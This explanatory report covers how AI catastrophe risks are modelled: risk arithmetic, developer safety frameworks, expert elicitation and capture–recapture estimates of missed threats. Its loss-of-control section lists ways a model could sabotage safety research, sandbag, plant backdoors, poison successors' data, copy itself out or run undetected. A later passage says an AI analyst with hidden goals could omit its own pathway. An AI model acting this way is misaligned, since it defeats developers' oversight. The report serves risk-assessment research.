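The expected cost would be $22.5 million if AI increased only the number of attempts, and $30 million if it increased only the success rate. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate increases, because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

The 3% comes from the four steps. Suppose criminals get in 30% of the time, 40% of those who get in manage to spread, half of those disable the backups, and half of those cause serious disruption. Multiplying these gives 3%. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 40% and the chance of spreading to 60%, the result is 6%.

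A developer who tested only whether the AI model helps people break in would see the rise from 30% to 40%. That implies a success rate of 4% and, with two attempts per group, an expected cost of $20 million. Even if the test were perfectly accurate, this estimate would be less than half the true figure. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and criticise developers for publishing little besides these scores.

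They also warn that estimates tend to leave out how one step depends on another. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with a 50% chance of getting in and a 70% chance of then spreading, while the other half have a 10% chance at each step. The averages are 30% and 40%, as before, and multiplying them gives 12%. But most of the groups that get in are skilled, and therefore more likely to spread, so the true chance of completing both steps is 18%, and the overall success rate is 4.5% instead of 3%.

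This arithmetic can't reveal a missing pathway, however much work goes into the four steps above. Suppose the model omits one attack a year on a company that supplies software to hundreds of hospitals, with a 1% chance of success and a cost of $3 billion if it succeeds. Including it would add an expected $30 million a year, twice the original total.

In December 2025, SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, published nine cyber risk models with much the same structure. The risk models estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the harm, both with and without help from AI. They divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and link the estimates to AI models' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks.

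The ransomware example is simpler than SaferAI's modelling in two important ways. SaferAI uses ranges based on expert judgement instead of single figures, and simulates many combinations of values from those ranges. It also accounts for new attackers who start because of AI, whereas the example keeps the number of groups at 50. If easy access to AI doubled that number, the expected cost would be $90 million.

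### Which threats developers include

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two ways that developers look for threats (*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2025). They start from a catastrophe and ask how AI could help cause it, or start from a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow. They use forecasts, workshops, tabletop exercises and expert consultations.

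Developers are most likely to include a threat in their safety frameworks if AI makes it noticeably worse than existing tools do, the harm would be very large, there is a credible way it could happen, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. The forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage. Ransomware that costs hospitals $45 million a year falls far short of that, although an attack that disabled most of a country's hospitals at once might not.

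Requiring a credible route is sensible but risky, since a threat can seem implausible just because nobody has worked out its steps. The forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about these routes and must avoid becoming "overly speculative".

Most frameworks then set two kinds of threshold. One is an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology" in an example from Meta. The other is the acceptable level of risk once safeguards are in place.

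Developers also have to choose what to compare that risk with. They can use a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, and count all the risk AI has added since then, or they can look at marginal risk, which is only what their own model adds to what is already available. The forum warns that marginal comparisons can lead to "risk creep". In the ransomware example, if ten successive AI models each raised the expected cost by 5%, it would go from $15 million to about $24 million, yet each developer could truthfully report that its own model had made little difference.

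By mid-2025, the forum had found an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers both automated AI research and loss of control, which have different pathways.

| Threat | Who or what causes the harm | Main steps | What developers mostly measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Individuals, small groups or well-funded teams | Get past the safeguards or steal the model; design or obtain an agent; produce it; release it | The model's knowledge and usefulness; how hard the safeguards are to evade |
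| Cyberattack | Criminals or states | Find a flaw; exploit it; spread; disrupt essential services | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws |
| Automated AI research | Whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself | AI does the research; progress speeds up; other dangers arrive before defences do | How well AI does research; the pace of progress |
| Loss of control | The model | The model gains access; it acts against its developer's wishes; nobody stops it; a catastrophe becomes more likely | The model's goals and its ability to hide what it is doing |

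### Biological and chemical weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates two threats. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs develops a new type of weapon.

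The second threat model is based on Anthropic's belief that the main obstacle to new weapons is the scarcity of experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. An AI model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of these experts throughout the process, from design and testing to formulation and release. The harm would have to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic adopted this definition in May 2026, when it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February had described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, so the current version includes somewhat smaller disasters but focuses on a narrower route to them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi accepts scarce expertise as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. For example, a team might need many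 small pieces of ordinary help but never a substitute for a world expert.

The tests cover only part of the pathway. Developers can measure what an AI model knows about biology, and researchers have run trials that compare novices with and without AI. Bug bounties and attempts by Anthropic's staff to defeat the safeguards give evidence about whether an attacker could get the model's help. No test measures how many people want to carry out such an attack, or whether they would give up halfway. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low", but with substantial uncertainty.

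### Cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum describes a threat model in which AI helps attackers find flaws, write code to exploit them and attack critical infrastructure. Developers typically test whether an AI model could make new kinds of attack possible or sharply reduce the expertise an attack requires. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all set thresholds for cyberattacks, among other threats.

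Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models for the ability to carry them out. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that these models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic has released. thezvi finds the lack of a threshold odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to need one, but thinks developers have to deal with the threat in practice.

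A high score on a cyber test is hard to interpret without a risk model. Defenders can use the abilities it measures to find and fix flaws, so those abilities could raise or lower the success rate of attacks in the ransomware example. The net effect depends on who gets access first and how quickly hospitals install updates, neither of which is a property of the AI model.

### Automated AI research

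In its February report, Anthropic described two ways the speed of automated research could lead to catastrophe. If people stayed in control of the AI systems, rapid research could upset the balance of power within or between countries. If the systems had dangerous goals, they could cause the harm themselves.

Anthropic's policy mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fast progress could be dangerous, but its tests cover only AI research, partly because progress in AI could bring on all the other threats and partly because AI research is easier to assess. AI research is a reasonable place to start, but Touzet and colleagues complain that what developers quantify often depends more on what they can measure than on which scenarios matter most.

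An AI model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if the rate of progress doubles and AI probably accounts for much of the increase. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, "effective" scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

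Readers of an earlier version couldn't tell whether it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant twice the progress. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, for instance if experiments have to wait for computers. The ammonia teams had a similar problem when they used "catastrophic rupture" for several different accidents.

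Both routes across the threshold are hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling on most relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do the work of junior researchers.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its August report had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

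Even a perfect measurement would cover only the middle of the pathway. It would show that AI research had sped up, but not whether governments could adapt in time or whether one company would gain too much power.

### Loss of control

In Anthropic's threat model for loss of control, an AI model with extensive access to an organisation's systems uses that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The February report sets out eight pathways:

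- holding back effort across safety research in general
- sabotaging particular safety research
- planting backdoors in code for future AI models to use
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running undetected inside Anthropic
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

Most of these are intermediate events, so a full pathway would have to continue from them to the catastrophe. If a model poisoned its successor's training data, the successor would still have to acquire dangerous goals, pass its safety tests, gain access to something important and act on those goals. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%.

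Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a more formal structure. According to thezvi, it divides the risk from the listed pathways into three kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or a reasonable person would accept. One kind is already known. Another is unknown and affects the model's behaviour widely, and the third is unknown and appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind $k$, the risk is the product of three factors:

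$$R = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. This formula resembles the one for ransomware, but Anthropic supports the terms with arguments and states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". thezvi agrees that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

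The scope also changed between the two reports. In February, the possible causes included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. thezvi reports that the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks this is a gap, because a model pursuing some other goal can do serious damage without intending to. Readers who compared only the reports' risk ratings would miss this change.

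The August report's overall conclusion depends on its claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient", because reducing the risk from eight pathways achieves little if most of the danger lies in a ninth. thezvi finds the list of pathways useful but rejects the claim. He argues that success against eight threats would be good evidence about unexpected ones only if Anthropic had not prepared for those eight specifically. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the list in mind, so they may work much less well against a pathway that isn't on it.

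### A human attacker or the model itself

Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" only for cases with an adversary who intends harm, while Anthropic also uses the term for mistakes and for AI models that act alone. The distinction matters because threats that involve such an adversary need different evidence than threats that don't.

When the attacker is human, the developer has to work out how much the AI model adds to what that person could already do. Police records and past attacks provide some information about attackers' motives and resources. Attackers also can't influence the developer's tests, so the existence of a ransomware group, for example, doesn't change how to interpret a good test result.

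When the threat comes from the model itself, the model may behave differently because it is being tested. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage when AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment and are good at deceiving people. Analysts would then have to consider the possibility that a model had manipulated much of the key evidence.

AI failures are also less independent. Fifty ransomware groups have different skills and plans, but thousands of copies of an AI model have the same training. If one copy has a dangerous tendency in some situation, all of them probably do. Multiplying the chance of misbehaviour by the number of copies may give the right average number of incidents, but it will badly underestimate the chance of many at once.

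Some threats combine the two. An employee could secretly train an AI model to pursue dangerous goals. Anthropic's August report treats this separately, as deliberately engineered misalignment. For automated AI research, the policy recommends that the industry protect itself against malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO".

### What the EU code demands

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding about method than most company frameworks. Touzet and colleagues point out that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. For each risk they identify, signatories must develop scenarios, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta declined.

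The code allows estimates in words instead of numbers, so a company could comply by giving a rating such as "low". It also lets signatories decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. A company could therefore model a few scenarios carefully and still omit an important one.

All signatories have to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, where AI changes people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic's policy has no such threshold, but the company notes that it deals with the legal obligations its policy doesn't cover in separate documents.

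### What developers publish and withhold

Developers publish their thresholds, general descriptions of the threats and many test results. Anthropic also publishes its criteria for choosing threat models, its pathways for loss of control and a risk rating for each threat. SaferAI has published the estimates in its cyber risk models, so outsiders can change an assumption and see how it affects the result.

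Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold material to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, and to avoid helping anyone cause harm. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. The February report omits one appendix entirely, including its title. Zinner reports that METR listed forecasts for future models among the redacted material. Those forecasts are important to the case that Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research, and the company hasn't said publicly which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

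Secrecy about biological weapons is easy to justify, since a complete description of a pathway would be a set of instructions. But it leaves the public able to see only that a developer has considered biological weapons, not which routes it has missed. Some outsiders see more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the August report, although Anthropic had the right to veto what METR's reviewers published.

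### Why there is no reference set

Scandariato and colleagues could score students against STRIDE's threat trees, and Shebl and colleagues could check hospital analyses against 22 incidents. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. If a threat model contained 8 real threats, we couldn't tell whether there were 8 to find or 80.

Past disasters can fill only part of the gap. The Frontier Model Forum notes that weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks have historical precedents, while threats from autonomous AI are entirely new. Even those precedents show only what people managed to do without AI. A catalogue of past biological attacks would omit methods that have so far been too difficult for anyone, which AI might make feasible.

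Agreement between companies is no substitute either, because developers share information through the forum, read one another's frameworks and draw on the same outside research. They may all have the same gaps, like the teams that worked from one diagram of the warfarin clinic.

The threat models also keep changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and a reference set that matched the first version might not match the last. The ransomware example is easier to check, because criminals attack hospitals often enough for researchers to count the attempts and the costs.

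## Could independent teams show what an AI threat model leaves out?

Independent teams could expose gaps in an AI threat model if one team finds a credible pathway that another missed. They couldn't show that the model is complete, because teams that find the same pathways may also share the same blind spots.

Safety engineers have compared teams in this way for hospital processes and the ammonia store. Nobody seems to have published a similar exercise for AI catastrophe, although a developer may have run one privately.

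### How to compare the teams

To test its list of eight pathways for loss of control, Anthropic could give several teams the same brief, covering what the AI model can do, which systems it can reach, how much harm counts as a catastrophe and how far ahead to look. The brief would leave out the eight pathways, because people who have seen a finished list find it hard to think of what is missing.

Even a short brief contains assumptions. If teams are told that the model runs only on the developer's computers, none of them is likely to consider a stolen copy. Letting each team draw its own diagram and write down its own assumptions can limit this problem.

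The teams would then work separately and describe every pathway in the same form: who or what starts it, the steps in order, and the harm at the end. Judges from outside the teams, who wouldn't know who wrote each pathway, would discard those that couldn't happen and decide which of the rest are the same. At least two judges should do this independently, so that the developer can see how often they disagree. Finally, the judges would compare the teams' lists with the original eight pathways.

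The most useful result would be a credible pathway that the developer hadn't considered. Even one would cast doubt on the claim in Anthropic's August report that its threat modelling is sufficient, and the developer could start work on a safeguard at once.

### How far published lists of AI risks overlap

Published lists of AI risks are a partial substitute for this exercise, because many different groups have written them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects such lists in a public database at MIT. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of the risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

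The average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Coverage ranged from one subdomain to 20, so every document left some out. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Two documents that each covered eight of the 24 subdomains at random would share about 2.7 of them (8 × 8 / 24), for a Jaccard index of about 0.20. The real overlap is probably somewhat higher, since some subjects are much more popular than others.

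The implications for threat models of catastrophe are unclear. Many of the documents had a narrower purpose, and a report on chatbots hasn't missed environmental harm if it wasn't meant to cover it. On the other hand, the subdomains are very broad. One covers cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm, so a document about ransomware and a document about engineered viruses would count as a match even though they have no pathway in common.

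The documents also aren't independent, because their writers can read each other's work. Slattery and colleagues, for example, built their subdomains by adapting an earlier list. Two documents may therefore agree only because one borrowed from the other.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, is still growing quickly. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, or 18 per document. The next three updates added about 23, 67 and 22 categories per new document. Much of this growth may be repetition, because the categories come from the documents' own lists, and different documents often use different names for the same danger. The growth is therefore only weak evidence that the search for risks is far from complete.

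A list this long can also make people overconfident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from Koessler and Schuett that such lists can reduce blind spots but may seem more complete than they are. The paper treats identifying events that have never happened before as an open problem.

### Estimating what every team missed

Analysts can also use the overlap between the pathways that two teams found to estimate how many pathways both teams missed. Potts and colleagues applied this technique, called capture–recapture, to the two groups at the warfarin clinic.

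Suppose team A finds 20 pathways, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A has found 10 of team B's 15, or two thirds. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the pathways, team A has probably found about two thirds of those as well. The total is then

$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pathways, so about five are missing.

With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise even if every assumption holds. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 29.5, with a 95% interval from 25 (the number already known) to about 36.

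Software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program or its design. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits the idea to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one "capture" and tried the method in 13 review sessions. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they couldn't tell at the time whether the estimates were right.

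An estimate of how many defects remain helps a software team decide whether to stop inspecting. If most of the defects found are on only one inspector's list, many more probably remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, which is more than many teams can spare. A comparison of AI threat models would probably need at least as many teams, since pathways to harm are harder to define than software defects.

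### When both teams have the same blind spot

Now suppose there are 30 further pathways that neither team could have found, because the members all had similar training and made the same assumptions. Team A still has 20 pathways and team B has 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 60, and the teams have missed 35 pathways instead of five. The 95% interval still ends at 36, so it doesn't reveal the error.

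Pathways don't have to be invisible to cause this error. Suppose that 30 of the 60 are easy to find and 30 are hard. Each team has a 60% chance of finding any given easy one and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 21 pathways, about 11 of which the other team also finds, so they estimate a total of about 40. They would think they had missed nine pathways when they had really missed 29, and nearly all of the 20 they hadn't allowed for would be hard.

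Even slight dependence between searches can distort an estimate of how much they missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) describes a simulation with three searches, in which the second had a 60% chance of finding an item that the first had found and a 50% chance of finding any other. Together the searches found 87.5% of the items, but an estimate that treated the first two as independent put the share at 95.4%. With 1,000 items, the searches would have missed 125, but the estimate would have put the number missed at about 42.

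Nobody can tell from the data whether this has happened. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate the number of actions AI agents had taken from three incomplete records, in tests where the true number was known. When the records lost actions at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. But when losses were a fifth higher among the actions that one of the records could never show, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time. They were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no reason to distrust them.

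Theodoro also ran a live test in which two of the records tended to fail at the same moment. The interval calculated from only those two contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, which showed the state the agents had left the system in, raised this to 269. Teams of people differ from computer logs, but adding a team that looks for threats in a different way probably also helps more than adding another team like the first.

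Theodoro concludes that users should judge the method's assumptions by how the records were designed, not by the estimate. For AI threat models, that means asking who was on each team, what they had read and what was in their brief.

The estimate is therefore more useful as a reason to keep looking than as a reason to stop. The developer should continue if the estimate is 20 missing pathways, but even if it is zero, there may be 30 that no team could see.

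### When do two pathways count as one?

Anyone measuring the overlap between teams' threat models must first decide which pathways match. Suppose one team writes that an AI model copies itself to outside computers, and another writes that it steals money and rents servers to run copies of itself. These could be one pathway with different details, or two pathways that need different safeguards, since a bank could block the second but not necessarily the first.

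The table shows how much depends on such decisions, using the same lists of 20 and 15 pathways.

| Matches the judges accept | Different pathways known | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 7 | 28 | 43 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

From the same two lists, a strict judge could conclude that 30 pathways are missing and a lenient one that only two are. This is a realistic worry because Potts and colleagues often disagreed when they first tried to match risks.

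Theodoro's results also depended on how actions were matched. With exact labels for each action, the intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in both kinds of task. When actions were matched by what they did, this fell to 89% for office tasks and 40% for work on computer infrastructure, because different actions with the same effect looked identical. Pathways to catastrophe have no exact labels, so judges can only match them by what they describe.

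Pathways that couldn't happen also distort the result. If team A added 10 far-fetched pathways that team B didn't have, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 45, although the real dangers hadn't changed. The judges have to remove such pathways first, but if they are too strict, they may also remove an unusual pathway that only one team was able to see.

A developer can partly avoid these problems by fixing the matching rules before the teams begin and reporting the estimate under both a strict rule and a lenient one. It could also count two pathways as one if the same safeguards would stop both. This would make the count more relevant to decisions, although judges might still disagree about which safeguards would work.

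### Can language models act as extra analysts?

Language models could make producing more threat models much less work. They might also check threats that people have found. Mbaka and Tuma planned an experiment on checking threats, and expected that people who trusted a model's first answer would accept more false ones.

Mbaka and colleagues published a related experiment in 2025, but it was about diagrams, so it doesn't settle whether a language model's advice helps. The pilot for the planned experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

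There is more evidence on whether AI models can find threats themselves. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) gave six models the designs of 100 systems for Amazon's cloud. Pairs of security engineers had written a reference threat model for each system.

The best results came from GPT-4.1, when it received a description of how the parts were connected and three worked examples. Its recall depended heavily on how finely the researchers classified the threats:

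| Classification | Recall of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| STRIDE, with six categories | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, a detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques | 49.9% |
| CWE, a detailed catalogue of software weaknesses | 39.1% |

Almost any long and varied list will include all six STRIDE categories, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The ATT&CK figure is a better measure of whether the model identified the same attacks as the engineers, although in some of the errors the model may have identified the correct threat but given it the wrong code. Munshi and colleagues did not report precision, and a model could have raised its recall by listing more threats.

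Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, who developed *ThreMoLIA*, the tool for analysing applications built on language models, have since tried a different reference set. Their 2026 paper, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a practice banking application into which its makers had deliberately put 63 security flaws. Because these flaws were known to exist, the reference set did not depend on expert judgement.

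Their tool, which used GPT-5, covered 46 of the flaws when it had only a data flow diagram and up to 54 when it had more documentation. An older Microsoft tool that works from fixed rules covered 35. On a smaller cloud application, the GPT-5 tool covered all seven flaws and the Microsoft tool covered four.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own tool. They also did not count false threats, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if it matches none of the flaws. The applications might have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognize.

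Other studies were less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two applications that use biometric login. The tools did poorly overall and were especially bad at finding the threats experts had found. Software matched the threats by comparing the meaning of sentences, so some of the apparent misses may have been matches it failed to recognise.

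Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, tested three models with four sets of instructions on one application. No combination came close to the human threat model in every STRIDE category, as judged by another language model. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on the easier task of sorting threats into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better but still weren't reliable, and extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity didn't consistently help.

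Newer models have surpassed nearly all of those in these studies and would probably score higher. But scores against a reference set of ordinary software threats are weak evidence of how well any model finds pathways to catastrophe, for which models have far fewer examples to learn from.

### Do language models miss the same threats?

Extra analysts are most useful if they miss different things. The results for the banking application suggest that two runs of one model miss many of the same things. Adamov and colleagues ran their tool in two configurations with different amounts of documentation. It covered 54 flaws in one and 52 in the other, and 58 when they merged the results. If the merged list includes everything from both, the two configurations shared 48 flaws and both missed the same five. Two independent searches with the same scores would have shared only one or two misses.

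This is also a rare chance to check capture–recapture against a known answer:

$$N \approx \frac{54 \times 52}{48} = 58.5$$

An analyst who trusted this estimate would have concluded that at most one flaw was left to find, when there were five. The Microsoft tool is a more extreme case. It follows fixed rules, so rerunning it on the same diagram would presumably produce the same list. The estimate would then be exactly 35 and would always miss the other 28 flaws, including all 10 in the application's AI customer support.

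Using models from different companies should help, but how much is less clear. Munshi and colleagues reported each model's average recall but not the overlap between the models' lists. Two models that each find half of the reference threats could together find anywhere from half to all of them. The data are public, so other researchers could measure the overlap.

Some evidence suggests that different models have similar weaknesses. The six tools that Mollaeefar and colleagues tested used various models and instructions, but as a group they struggled most with expert-level threats. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that models tend to stop too early when a file of code contains many flaws. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of flaws in C programs with one flaw each, but only 39% in programs with nine.

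Models that all stop early don't necessarily miss the same flaws. Merging their lists would work very well if each model found a different three or four of the nine flaws, but it would add almost nothing if they all found the same obvious ones. Asking a model to continue after its first answer might also help with early stopping, but it can't help with a threat the model would never suggest.

There is good reason to expect shared blind spots about AI catastrophe, because language models are trained on much the same published material, including many of the papers that human experts in the field have read. If five models all suggest a pathway from a well-known paper, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to five.

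Loss of control is harder to cover when the analyst is an AI model, because that model may be the source of the danger. A model with hidden goals could leave the pathway it intended to use out of the threat model, and copies of it would have the same reason to do so. A developer could use an older or unrelated model instead, but that model might have less information about what the newer one can do.

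### Who could be on the teams?

Few people know enough to work out a complete pathway, particularly for new biological weapons, so four separate teams could easily be made up of people who trained together or have read the same few papers.

The published safety frameworks could narrow the search further. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of them concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover less systematically how people deploy it and what it can access. Teams that prepare by reading these frameworks may all overlook a danger that comes from how a hospital or an army connects a fairly ordinary model to its equipment.

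One remedy is to choose teams for their differences. A team of AI researchers could start from the model's abilities and work forwards, and a team of public health or military planners could start from a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. Ziosi and colleagues mention fishbone analysis, an established technique for working backwards, although it works badly for causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between developers. Another team could include people who know how organisations fail but have never worked on AI, with a technical adviser to answer their questions.

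Choosing such different teams makes the estimate of missing pathways less reliable, because teams that look in different places share fewer pathways even if they have found nearly everything. For example, suppose there are 30 pathways, and one team finds 20 and another finds 15, but their different starting points leave them with only six in common. Together they have found 29, but the estimated total would be 50, so they would think 21 were missing when only one was. Because this error encourages more searching, a developer who mainly wants to find new pathways should accept it.

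Secrecy would make it harder to recruit teams, but a developer could still publish the result. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that capture–recapture with two inspectors requires only the number of defects that only the first found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. A developer could release the same three numbers for its threat models, along with the matching rules and a description of the teams, without describing any pathways.

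## Can expert judgement supply the probabilities?

Experts can put a probability on every step of a pathway to AI catastrophe, but nobody can yet check the probabilities that matter most, and well-qualified people disagree widely about them. On one panel, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

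For dangers with little historical data, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 specialists. They see elicitation partly as a way to compensate for AI tests that measure abilities instead of real-world risk.

### How estimates enter a risk model

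An analyst splits a pathway into steps, asks experts to estimate each one, and combines the estimates, usually by multiplying them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Its model has six parameters, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths if an outbreak spreads.

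Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI. His estimate rose to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers plan. His 90% ranges were 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, so his uncertainty about each figure was much larger than the difference between them.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers worked with his model and had access to his report.

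### Delphi and Cooke's method

When experts meet and talk, a senior or talkative person can sway the rest. To limit this, the Delphi procedure has experts answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and reasons, everyone revises their own answer, and the process repeats. SaferAI uses a modified version called the IDEA protocol, which has two rounds of estimates. Between rounds, the experts discuss their estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The analyst then averages the second-round estimates.

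Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who estimate well on test questions. Each expert answers the real questions and also some from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated expert who answers 20 test questions should miss about two. An expert who misses ten is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

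The evidence suggests that this weighting helps overall. In 2017 Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies that had used the method, calculating the weights from 80% of the test questions and trying them on the rest. The weighted estimates scored higher than a simple average in 26 studies, on a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, even though the simple average was better calibrated. That is a drawback for a threat model, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst case.

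Cooke's method also needs test questions that resemble the real ones. For AI catastrophe, the obvious candidates are forecasting questions about AI progress and the results of laboratory experiments, but it is unclear whether experts who do well on these are also better at estimating the probability of catastrophe.

### SaferAI's pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the IDEA protocol on one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have broken into a large company try to develop and deploy malware there. They told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure that came from professional forecasters.

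The experts then saw five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models. The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Of the twenty people invited, seven stayed to the end. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

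The experts worked in two separate groups. These are their estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken humans about four hours:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the average gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to 25. Anyone who had run only one group would have concluded that the experts agreed. If the other steps stayed the same, group B's answer would imply that the overall chance of a successful attack rises by about a third, while group A's would imply that it more than doubles.

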